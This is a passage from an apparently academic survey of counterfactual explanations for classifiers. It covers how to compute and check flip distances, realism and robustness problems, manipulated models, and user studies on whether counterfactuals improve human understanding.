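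Standard measures of fit don't reveal these errors. On the credit card data, LIME's equation put over 94 percent of the test cases on the right side of the boundary, and its predicted probabilities were off by 0.08 on average. But the error in a flip distance is roughly the error in the score divided by the slope. If the probability changes by only 0.1 per deviation, an error of 0.08 moves the estimated flip by 0.8 deviations, over three times the permitted 0.25. On the census data, one version of CLEAR explained 97 percent of the variation in the nearby cases, yet only 59 percent of its flips were within 0.25 deviations.

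A simpler equation is less accurate. CLEAR's fidelity on the census data was 35 percent with at most eight terms and 80 percent with 14. Further terms brought little or no improvement on most datasets. An analyst who publishes a short equation should therefore put the actual flip distances next to it and leave out any term whose flips the equation gets badly wrong.

### Summarising many instances

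An auditor usually wants to know how a classifier treats a whole group of people. Averaging each feature's flip distance over the group can be badly misleading because some instances have no flip distance.

Suppose the bank has refused ten applicants who fall short of the threshold by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The sixth is the original applicant, and the other nine have the same permitted moves.

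| Feature | Applicants whose label flips | Average distance of those flips | Applicants whose label flips within 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70% | 0.93 | 40% |
| Savings | 40% | 0.80 | 30% |
| Years in job | 20% | 0.63 | 20% |
| Debt repaid | 40% | 1.33 | 20% |
| Time since last late payment | 20% | 1.25 | 10% |

Years in job has the shortest average distance, even though income flips the label at a shorter distance for every applicant here whose label can flip at all. This happens because the average for years in job covers only the two people closest to approval, while the average for income also includes people much further away. The last column avoids this problem by counting everybody. Calculating it at several distances shows the whole distribution, and its value at the longest permitted distance is the share of applicants whose label flips at all.

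The analyst can summarise combinations by counting the instances for which two features belong to the same minimal flip set. Savings and debt repaid appear together for six of the ten applicants, and income and savings for three. These counts don't measure interaction, because the loan score has none. Income and savings appear together only for the three applicants furthest from approval, for whom raising income alone isn't enough. If the bank refused more people with very low scores, the pair would become more common even if the classifier stayed the same.

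Averages of responsibility or necessity include everyone but can combine very different cases. A feature with a responsibility of 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest has the same average as one with 1/2 for all of them. In the first case, the classifier may be treating two groups differently. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school network, for example, the nearest counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white ones, and an average could hide that pattern. Averaging flip distances can also hide their direction, so a feature that flips some labels by rising and others by falling looks the same as one that flips them in only one direction.

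Mothilal and colleagues found that two methods can agree on how important features are on average but disagree about individuals. On the census records, the average importance scores from LIME and SHAP were strongly correlated. For the same person, however, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, and SHAP ranked race and occupation higher. An auditor who compared only the averages would have thought the methods interchangeable, even though they could give a person different main reasons for her own refusal.

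## Checking whether a flip can be trusted

An auditor who ranks features by their flips needs to be able to trust each flip. The quickest check is to submit the reported case to the classifier in one call and see whether the label changes.

A reported change can fail to flip the label. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, tried LORE, a program that describes counterfactuals as rules. When they applied the rules, some of the resulting cases kept their original label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked several language models for the smallest change that would flip their own prediction of a person's income, and on average only 36.3 percent of the answers worked. When the models could propose a change of any size, 97.1 percent did. Rounding can also cause this failure. If the label flips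 at 1.504 deviations and the report prints 1.50, the printed case keeps the old label.

A flip that passes this check can still be misleading.

### Cases that could not exist

Suppose the bank permits ages from 18 to 70 and job tenures from 0 to 40 years. It refuses a 20-year-old who has been in her job for 2 years, and a search finds that it would approve her if she had been there for 15. Both values are within the permitted ranges, but together they would mean that she started the job at age five.

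No real record influenced the label at that point, so the label depends on how the classifier extrapolates. A second classifier could give the same scores, except that it subtracts 5 points if the job began before the applicant was 14. They would agree on every real applicant, so no test on real records could tell them apart. Yet the first approves the 20-year-old at 15 years in the job, and the second may never approve her. The flip therefore describes the first classifier, but it isn't evidence of how the bank treats anybody.

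Sometimes the changed case is ordinary, but the change needed to reach it is impossible. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a borrower's age falls from 45 to 21. Like the diabetes patient's age flip, this one is useless as advice but still describes how the classifier behaves.

Three kinds of check can catch unrealistic cases. A *constraint check* compares the changed case with written rules, such as "years in job cannot exceed age minus 14". It is exact where a rule applies, but it misses impossible cases that no rule covers.

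A *neighbour check* measures how far the changed case lies from real ones. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses the average distance to all the training cases with the new label:

$$\text{Imp}(x')=\frac{1}{|X_{y'}|}\sum_{x\in X_{y'}}\text{dist}(x,x')$$

Here *x′* is the changed case and *X_{y′}* is the set of training cases with the new label *y′*. This average can miss a gap in the data. Suppose half of the approved applicants have the value 0 on some feature and the other half have 10. A changed case at 5, where there are no applicants, has an average distance of 5, but so does one at 0, where half of them are. Averaging over only the five nearest cases gives a distance of 5 for the first and 0 for the second.

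A *density check* estimates how common such cases are. The *local outlier factor*, which CounterFlowNet uses, compares the density of the data around the changed case with the density around its neighbours. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods, instead trains a normalizing flow on the cases that the classifier gives each label, then computes the logarithm of the changed case's probability density. Because that number means little by itself, an analyst could also compute it for the real approved applicants and flag a changed case that scores lower than 95 percent of them.

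### How much further realistic flips lie

The nearest flip may lie in a region with no data, and then the nearest realistic one must be further away. The CounterFlowNet experiments give some idea of the difference by comparing CounterFlowNet, which builds a counterfactual one feature at a time, with a version of DiCE that searches among the training records. The distances cover numerical features only, and a lower outlier score means a more typical case.

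| Data | Distance, CounterFlowNet | Distance, DiCE | Outlier score, CounterFlowNet | Outlier score, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bank marketing | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Credit card default | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Lending Club | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

DiCE's cases were more typical on all five datasets, but they lay 1.5 to 2.6 times as far away. Realism doesn't explain all of the extra distance, because DiCE also changed more of the numerical features. Changing one setting within a single program gives a cleaner comparison. When the researchers gave realism more weight in CounterFlowNet, its cases became more typical and moved further from the instance. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off for sequences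 of measurements.

Constraints also increase distance. On the census data, CounterFlowNet's average distance was 0.22 without constraints and 0.24 when sex and race had to stay fixed and age could not fall. It rose to between 0.28 and 0.33 when country and marital status also had to stay fixed and education could not fall. The outlier scores rose from 0.22 to 0.24 or 0.25, so obeying these rules did not make the cases more typical. A case that passes a constraint check therefore still needs a density or neighbour check.

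Strict constraints can rule out a flip. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, used census records with five features. Their rules fixed age and sex, let education move by one level, allowed only listed changes of occupation, and let weekly working hours change by at most 10. DiCE found flips for 74.2 percent of 1,000 people, but only 4.2 percent of its counterfactuals obeyed the rules. PACE, which considers only cases that obey the rules, found flips for 24.0 percent of the people.

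The rules forbid some changes that people do make, such as going from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, so the 4.2 percent may understate how many of DiCE's cases were possible. When Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules, which raised the average number of allowed cases per person from 57 to 925, an exhaustive search found flips for 82.7 percent of people. In a check that doesn't depend on the rules, the average distance to the five nearest training cases was 0.354 for PACE's counterfactuals and 0.944 for those of an unconstrained search, so the rules kept the changed cases closer to real people.

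Requiring flips to be realistic can also leave less variety to choose from. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight programs on 140 datasets and found that realistic counterfactuals were often less varied, especially where features were strongly related.

Developers can train a classifier so that the altered inputs that flip its label, called counterfactuals, are more realistic. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) reports that this brought counterfactuals about 10 percent closer to real cases on three real-world tabular datasets but had no significant effect on two others. The method doesn't help someone check a classifier that has already been trained.

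### When other features move too

Income's flip distance of 1.5 deviations holds if only that entry on the form changes. In life, a person who earns more may also save more. Suppose that each extra deviation of income causes this applicant's savings to rise by 0.6 deviations. If *g* is the gap to the threshold, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of income and savings, and *b* is the effect of income on savings, the rise in income that she needs is

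$$d=\frac{g}{w_1+b\,w_2}=\frac{1.2}{0.8+0.6\times 0.5}=1.09$$

Saving more doesn't raise her salary, so savings alone would still have to rise by 2.4 deviations, more than the permitted 1.4.

| What changes | What happens to the other feature | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income, on the form | Nothing | 1.5 |
| Income, in life | Savings rise by 0.6 per deviation | 1.09 |
| Savings, on the form or in life | Nothing | 2.4 |
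| Savings, with income set to the value typical for them | Income rises by 0.6 per deviation | 1.22 |

The last row shows how a realism check can lead to a false conclusion about the world. If every applicant's savings depend on income in this way, and both features have a standard deviation of 1, people with one deviation more savings have on average 0.6 deviations more income. A program that keeps changed cases typical may therefore raise income whenever it raises savings. It would report a flip when savings rise by 1.22 deviations, which is within the permitted range, but saving that much more would not get her the loan. The records alone show that the two features are correlated, but not which one affects the other.

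Dependence between features can also increase the distance. If she has to change employers to earn more, and her years in job fall by 0.5 deviations for each deviation her income rises, the score gains only 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 per deviation of income. She then needs her income to rise by 2.0 deviations, which is the most the range allows.

An analyst can check a flip by listing the features that would respond if the person really made the change, and asking someone who knows the field how strongly they would respond. The remedy is to let those features change during the search, but this requires a causal model, which analysts seldom have. Most of the literature therefore assumes that features are independent. Virgolin and Fracaros also make this assumption, and suggest that later work could treat features that affect each other as one group. An analyst who can only estimate *b* can report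 a range of distances. If savings rise by between 0 and 0.6 for each deviation of income, the distance lies between 1.09 and 1.5.

Even a correct causal distance describes only the model's label, which may differ from the outcome the person cares about. For example, a diabetes classifier might use a feature recording whether the patient takes insulin. Deleting the insulin from the record might flip the label to "no diabetes", but a patient who stopped taking it could become seriously ill, because taking insulin is a sign of the disease and not its cause. The flip shows that the model's label would change if this entry changed. A claim that the patient's health would change needs medical evidence, which calls to the classifier can't supply.

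### Labels that change back

A flip may hold only for a narrow band of values. For the classifier with the odd band of approvals, the label flips to approval when income rises by 0.5 deviations, back to refusal at 0.7, and to approval again at 1.5. Someone who was told that a rise of 0.5 is enough, and whose income then rose by 0.8, would be refused again.

A sweep of the whole range detects the reversal, and the report should then give all three values. An applicant who wants advice needs the 1.5, while an auditor looking for odd behaviour will care more about the band.

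Noise is harder to deal with, because an exact flip distance leaves no margin. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that if a person moves toward the nearest counterfactual but falls short by any amount, the label doesn't change. This is because any case on the way that had the new label would itself be a nearer counterfactual.

Changes in the other features can undo the flip too. With 1.5 deviations more income, the loan applicant's score is exactly 0. Suppose each of her other four features drifts at random by the time she reapplies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The resulting change in her score has a standard deviation of

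$$0.1\times\sqrt{0.5^2+0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.073$$

Half of all drifts lower the score, so she has only a 50 percent chance of approval. If her income rises by 1.65 instead, which adds a margin of a tenth to the distance, the score starts at 0.12 and her chance is about 95 percent.

Virgolin and Fracaros measured the effect on five datasets about credit risk, income, house prices, factory productivity and repeat offending. For each, they specified how far chance might move the features. For example, savings might end up 10 percent above or below the plan, and court delays might add up to two years to a defendant's age. They then applied 100 random disturbances to each counterfactual and calculated the total change needed to still reach the intended case.

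That total was generally 5 to 10 times the planned cost, and on the income data it exceeded 100 times. This is partly due to their definition of cost, half of which is the share of features that have to change, however slightly. If a plan changes one feature and nine others drift a little, reversing the drift can bring the total to almost ten times the planned cost. They also chose the sizes of the disturbances themselves, and admit that experts in each field would choose better. The cases that nobody could repair are therefore more informative than the size of the multiple. On the data about repeat offending, drift in a feature that the plan had left alone often put the intended case out of reach, since nobody can become younger. A shortfall in a feature that the plan does change can always be repaired by changing that feature further in the same direction.

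A search that allowed for disturbances from the start found counterfactuals that required 1 to 7 times as much change as ordinary ones if no disturbance occurred. Repairing an ordinary counterfactual afterwards usually required much more change. An ordinary search sometimes finds a robust counterfactual by chance, but how often depends heavily on the data. With random forests, the ordinary result matched the one that allowed for shortfalls for 84 percent of instances in the house price data and 4 percent in the income data.

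One suggested check for features that the plan leaves alone is to draw 64 random variants of the changed case and count how many keep the new label. This works with any classifier, but even if all 64 variants keep the label, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6 percent.

### Two similar people, two different flips

A small difference between two instances can change which flip is nearest. Take the score *x*² − 1 again, where the label changes at −1 and 1. At *x* = 0.01 the nearest flip is upwards, and at *x* = −0.01 it is downwards. Two people with these nearly identical values would get opposite advice, even though the classifier gives them the same score. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) shows that any program that reports only the nearest counterfactual has this problem, even if its search is exact.

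The distance is more stable than the direction. In the example, it is 0.99 for both people. Leofante and Potyka prove that if all features are allowed to change, the distances from two instances with the same label to their nearest counterfactuals differ by no more than the distance between the two instances.

Their result doesn't extend to flip distances for one feature. Suppose the odd band of approvals between 0.5 and 0.7 exists only for people with at least the applicant's current savings. Someone with one dollar less in savings would then have a flip distance of 1.5 for income instead of 0.5. A reviewer can test for such jumps by repeating the search from several slightly altered copies of the instance. Reporting the nearest flip on each side fixes the change of direction.

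### Flips that a retrained classifier removes

If the bank retrains its classifier, the weight of income might fall from 0.8 to 0.75 while the applicant's score stays at −1.2. Her income would then have to rise by 1.6 standard deviations, so she would still be refused after the promised rise of 1.5.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether counterfactuals keep their new label after the model changes. They generated counterfactuals for small neural networks on four datasets with eight methods, six of them designed to withstand model changes. They then changed each network in eight ways, 25 times each, and rechecked the labels. The changes included small random shifts in the network's learned numbers, retraining from different random starting values, and retraining on a resampled version of the data.

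Retraining the networks from new starting values changed only 4.57 percent of their predictions on test cases, but on the breast cancer data it invalidated half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method. These counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change a label. Slightly shifting the learned parameters changed 0.95 percent of predictions and left 96 percent of the counterfactuals valid.

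Guarantees against one kind of model change gave little protection against another. A method called APΔS certifies, with a stated confidence, that its counterfactuals will stay valid under small shifts in the model's learned parameters. On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of them stayed valid after such shifts, but only 11 percent did after the model was retrained from new starting values. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that this is consistent with the certificate, which doesn't cover retraining.

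The most durable method was RobX, which moves a counterfactual towards a real training case where the classifier's score is high and varies little nearby. At least 99.4 percent of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change on every dataset, but they lie farther from the original cases. On a dataset of home-equity loans, the average distance was 0.959 with a moderate requirement for stability and 1.367 with a strict one, though the two versions were equally durable.

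The world can change more than these tests allow for. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) tested RobX counterfactuals while the relation between features and labels shifted gradually and the classifier kept learning. On one artificial data stream, only 29 percent of the original counterfactuals still worked at the end with one type of classifier, and 35 percent with another. Updating the counterfactuals along the way prevented most of the loss, but keeping them realistic as the data shifted moved them further from the original cases.

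A flip can fail on a retrained network even when the original classifier is highly accurate. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 8s with 99.95 percent accuracy. They used the REVISE method to turn 1s into 8s, then trained ten more networks from different starting values. On average, the new networks still labelled 19.5 percent of these counterfactuals as 1s. For a network that recognised several digits, the failure rate was 4.6 percent. The experiment covers one simple set of images, so the difference between the two tasks may not hold elsewhere.

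Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. If an auditor wants to know what the bank's present classifier does, a later version is irrelevant. If the analyst implies that income is decisive in lending decisions generally, or promises an applicant a loan next year, the analyst should retrain the classifier ten or twenty times and give the range of distances, which requires the training data. An outsider who receives scores can use RobX's test, which classifies many slightly altered copies of the changed case and subtracts the standard deviation of their scores for the new label from the average. A low result is a warning that the flip may not last, but a high one doesn't guarantee that it would survive a large change in the model.

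### Classifiers built to mislead

Slack and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a model can be built so that several widely used search methods return misleading counterfactuals. They propose three defences, each with a drawback. Adding noise to the starting point of the search makes results vary from run to run. Searching over fewer features may leave out the one that matters. A simpler model gives less room for manipulation, but it may be less accurate, and an outside auditor can't insist on one.

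Leofante and Potyka reply that these observations are useful but don't amount to an algorithm. They propose reporting many counterfactuals. If a program returns every counterfactual whose distance is within ε of the minimum, an instance's nearest counterfactual also appears in the list for every instance with the same label less than ε/2 away. This list can be infinite, so their practical program returns only a varied selection, which loses the guarantee.

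A search that steps through one feature's whole range is harder to mislead than one that follows the slope of the score from a starting point, because it classifies every step regardless of the slope. But no search can reveal whether the bank has given the auditor a different classifier from the one it uses on customers. To check that, the auditor has to compare the classifier's labels with the bank's actual decisions.

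### A checklist for reviewers

1. Submit the changed case to the classifier exactly as printed, with its rounded values.
2. Find the permitted range, the unit and the step size. A coarse step can miss a nearer flip, so treat the distance as an upper limit unless the analyst has proved that nothing nearer exists.
3. Check the changed case against written rules, then compare its distance to the five nearest real cases with the same figure for ordinary cases.
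4. If the case is an image, look for other attributes that changed along with the named one.
5. Ask what happens beyond the flip, up to the end of the range.
6. Draw random variants of the changed case and of the original, and see how often the new label and the distance hold.
7. If the claim extends beyond the present classifier, ask for the distances on retrained versions.
8. If the search started from one point and followed the slope of the score, repeat it from other points or replace it with a full sweep.
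9. Read the sentence that reports the flip. If it promises that a person's loan, health or grade would change, ask for the causal evidence.

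## Whether flip distances help people understand a classifier

A reviewer can confirm a flip with one call to the classifier, but finding out whether it helps people understand the classifier requires an experiment with them. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactuals and found that researchers had tested only 21 percent of them on users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that only about 7 percent of papers included user tests of the specific properties of the method they proposed.

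Researchers have run more experiments since then. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) cites twelve studies as a sign of improvement. But the number of methods has grown too. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports over 350, so the share tested on people may be no higher than before.

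An explanation might help people predict the classifier's labels on new cases, or notice that the classifier is faulty or biased. It might also just make them more satisfied with the classifier or more willing to trust it, without helping them understand it any better.

### Predicting labels on new cases

Warren and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a one-feature search. They told 127 people recruited online that they were testing an app that labels drinkers as over or under the legal limit for driving. A standard formula produced the labels from five features: units of alcohol, duration of drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. The researchers wrote each counterfactual by changing one feature until the label flipped. They changed alcohol in steps of one unit, duration in steps of 15 minutes, and weight in steps of 15 kilograms, and they switched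 gender or stomach fullness to the other value.

Participants first judged 40 drinkers and saw the app's label after each answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. Each satisfaction or trust score in the table is the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5.

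| Group | People | Correct answers, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers in every 40. The paper reports a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.22, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.57, a medium-sized effect. The counterfactual and causal groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that giving the distance to the flip helped more than naming the feature. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports a similar pattern in two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people.

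Participants also did better on questions about categorical features. Between the first and second phases, their accuracy improved for gender (*d* = 0.50) and stomach fullness (*d* = 0.39) but not for units, weight or duration. Warren and colleagues conclude that people understand explanations about categorical features more readily. However, the improvement was similar in all three groups, including the one that saw no explanations, so it is evidence about the features rather than the counterfactuals. The researchers suggest that the number of values a feature takes may matter. In the materials, duration took 60 values and weight 36, while gender and stomach fullness took two each.

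In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used the same alcohol task and an unfamiliar version in which an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Their counterfactuals gave a direction, such as "more units of alcohol", but no distance. In the first experiment, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's labels for 16 new ones. They were equally accurate after counterfactual and causal explanations, averaging 66 percent for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50 percent. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped.

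In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's labels more often after counterfactuals than after causal explanations, but the type of explanation accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation between people. Counterfactuals worked better only for cases the app had labelled safe or under the limit. Causal explanations worked better for cases labelled unsafe or over the limit. Celar and Byrne suggest that people benefit most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. If they are right, a plain statement of why the bank refused a loan may be more useful to the applicant than a counterfactual, which mentions approval.

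The most recent experiment used a model that predicts a number, the price of a house, instead of a label. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, assigned 236 people recruited online to four groups. One group saw no explanations and another saw SHAP values. A third saw a single counterfactual, a changed version of the house that the model would price 50,000 lower. The fourth saw a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature.

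For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's price and estimated the true one. Only the group that saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations of the transformed errors. The group that saw single counterfactuals had errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. For the next 20 houses, participants guessed the model's price before seeing it, and no group did significantly better than any other.

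The second test measures understanding better, because a participant could do well in the first just by copying the model's price. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior, but they found no significant difference between the three types of explanation. Ranges still seem worth testing with classifiers, since a sweep of one feature already finds them and reporting them would require no extra calls.

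### Nearest or realistic counterfactuals

Realistic flips usually lie further from the instance than the nearest ones, so an analyst may have to choose between them. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested which kind people learn more from. Participants played a 12-round game in which they fed a pack of imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants, and a decision tree calculated how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, the game showed them a mixture that would have given a better result. One group saw the nearest such mixture, and the other saw one from the tree's training data.

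The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the results of the 74 who passed checks on attention and effort. They had expected the realistic counterfactuals to work better, but the group that saw the nearest ones ended with more aliens. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, with *d* = 0.69 and 1.10, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. Each round multiplied the size of the existing pack, so the large effects at the end partly reflect small advantages that built up earlier.

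The group with larger packs did not show a better understanding of which features mattered. Only three plants affected growth, and two of them did so by determining whether the third had any effect. At the end, participants judged whether each of the five plants was relevant. The group that saw the nearest counterfactuals got 2.85 right on average, compared with 3.21 for the other group and 2.5 for random answers. Only the other group did significantly better than chance. People can therefore use counterfactuals to get better results from a model without learning which features it depends on.

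Kuhl and colleagues also report in an earlier study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), that the nearest counterfactuals helped players more than no explanation did. In the first experiment, players without explanations learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment with a simpler model.

Neither study is good evidence that a bank should ignore whether its counterfactuals are realistic. People can't tell whether a diet for an alien is realistic, but a loan applicant would notice a counterfactual in which she started work at age five.

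### Spotting a faulty or biased model

Celar and Byrne also tested what happens when the app is wrong. They reversed every label and explanation so that, for example, drinking fewer units put a person over the limit. In one experiment, 184 people predicted the app's labels, and in a second, 186 people made their own decisions.

People rated the explanations as much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. The topic accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the first experiment and 40 percent in the second. People probably noticed that the alcohol explanations contradicted what they knew, and had no such knowledge about the chemicals. Counterfactual explanations did not help them more than causal ones.

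Noticing that something was wrong didn't help people predict what the app would do. After seeing 16 reversed alcohol cases, they predicted the app's labels correctly only 42 percent of the time, worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge of alcohol instead of what they had seen. For chemicals they were right 52 percent of the time.

Most real faults are much harder to catch than an app getting everything backwards. An auditor is more likely to face a classifier that is usually right but treats one feature, such as country of birth, improperly. Warren and colleagues describe two earlier studies that come closer to that situation. In one, explanations of how the input would have to change to alter the outcome helped people spot unfairness in individual cases better than other kinds of explanation did. In the other, people using an app that recommended insulin doses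 tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong if they saw explanations contrasting the recommendation with an alternative.

### Satisfaction without understanding

In Warren and colleagues' alcohol experiment, people who saw counterfactuals reported more satisfaction (*d* = 0.76) and trust (*d* = 0.88) than people who saw causal explanations, but the two groups predicted the labels about equally well. Similarly, participants in Celar and Byrne's first experiment rated counterfactuals as more helpful. The type of explanation accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings but made no difference to participants' predictions.

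Warren and colleagues warn that people could come to trust a system without gaining any insight into it, but their results are only weak evidence of that danger. The counterfactual group was not significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group, which saw no explanations. Much of the gap between the counterfactual and causal groups comes from the unusually low ratings for causal explanations.

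Röber and colleagues measured trust by having participants choose, for each of 30 houses, whether the model or they themselves would estimate the price. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a gift card. When participants could see all ten features, those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those without explanations, a very large difference of 3.99 in log-odds. With three of the features hidden, the groups did not differ significantly. Relying on the model was usually sensible, because it tended to make smaller errors than the participants. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether ranges would also have led people to trust a bad model.

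Other studies measure only which counterfactuals people like. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) asked 167 people to rate counterfactuals for satisfaction and four other qualities. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found, in a pilot study of 20 people, that participants preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81 percent of cases. After a second study, in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, the researchers built a model of how people choose that predicted their preferences with 84.37 percent accuracy. These results are useful for giving advice, because people differ in which changes they find easy.

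### Overlooking other routes to the label

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that counterfactual explanations highlight some features and withhold others. If a bank tells a loan applicant only that more income would have got her approved, she won't learn that saving more and repaying more debt would also have been enough.

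Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether people find ways of changing a label that a counterfactual doesn't show. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship, and chose courses to get each student accepted as soon as possible. The classifier used four skills, and seven combinations of courses led to acceptance. Participants saw either a counterfactual or a ranked list of the three most important skills, neither of which took the course timetable into account. In some tasks, the timetable allowed students to complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, but another successful combination took only two.

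The first two rows of the table come from an experiment with 100 people, and the last two come from a later experiment with 102. The semester counts are averages over accepted plans.

| Explanation | Plans accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| List of skills | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
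| List of skills | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Every accepted plan took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about 90 percent of the plans took three, compared with about 47 percent with the list of skills. This is a large effect (*r* = 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). Yet 74 percent of participants preferred the counterfactual to the list.

A second counterfactual increased the share of accepted plans but did not help people find the faster route when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable. When one of the two did fit, participants usually chose it, and they needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the list. Participants seldom found a route they had not been given, which supports reporting all the minimal flip sets instead of only the nearest flip. However, the experiment never showed people more than two counterfactuals.

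Someone can follow a counterfactual without thinking it is the only way to change the label. Participants knew it would work, and some may have preferred a slow but certain plan to a faster one that might fail. No one asked them to explain how the classifier worked.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) provides more direct evidence of how people interpret unchanged features. In its experiment, 29 participants said that they saw no change in the background of the counterfactual images and therefore considered the background irrelevant. Its colour had changed slightly. As with race in the law-school network, even an unchanged background would not have proved that the classifier ignored it.

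### How many changed features people can use

Stopping a search at pairs or triples of features saves a great deal of computation. Many researchers also assume that people find larger combinations too hard to understand, which would be another reason to stop there. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists a small number of changed features among the most frequent requirements for counterfactuals, on the grounds that it makes them easier to understand and act on.

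There is little experimental evidence, and it is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features. But Warren's thesis reports two experiments, with 213 and 313 people, in which participants generally preferred simpler explanations, though this depended on factors such as how probable the explanation was. All of these results are about preference, and someone may like an explanation with four changes because it seems thorough but still be unable to predict the next label from it.

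Combinations may also be difficult because people have to reason about several hypothetical changes. In another study that Warren and colleagues describe, people had to decide whether a system's recommendation would change if one input changed. They took longer, found the task harder and made more mistakes than when they predicted the recommendation directly from the inputs. Understanding a pair that flips the label only when both features move means considering at least four such cases. A small table like the one for the lender's two faults might help, but none of the experiments here tested one.

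An analyst who stops at sets of three features should give the computation needed for a larger search as the reason. To find out how many changed features readers can use, researchers would have to show different groups one, two, three or four and compare how well each group predicts the classifier's labels on new cases.

### What the experiments leave open

Nearly all the participants were members of the public who completed a short task online for a small payment. Auditors and analysts know more about the subject and have more time and a stronger reason to find faults. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) calls the results of user tests mixed and sometimes inconclusive, and cites evidence that familiarity with the subject can matter more than the counterfactuals. Professionals may also reject counterfactuals altogether. Yacoby, Green and colleagues studied how judges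 respond to counterfactuals for a risk assessment, and the title of their 2022 study begins "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

The participants also received ready-made counterfactuals, usually one per case. People might learn more by choosing which feature to move and seeing the label change than by only reading the result. The alien game comes closest to this because players chose each mixture, but the game still supplied the counterfactuals.

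No participant in these experiments saw a full table of flip distances with "no flip" entries and minimal flip sets. Warren and colleagues deliberately excluded "no flip" cases by replacing any drinker whose label could not be flipped by changing the chosen feature. Their participants therefore never had to interpret a "no flip" entry, which is the part of the loan table a reader could most easily misread.

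A direct test would give one group of auditors the full table, another group the nearest counterfactual, and a third only the labels. Each group would then predict labels for new cases and look for a bias, which the researchers would plant in only some of the classifiers so that they could also count false alarms.
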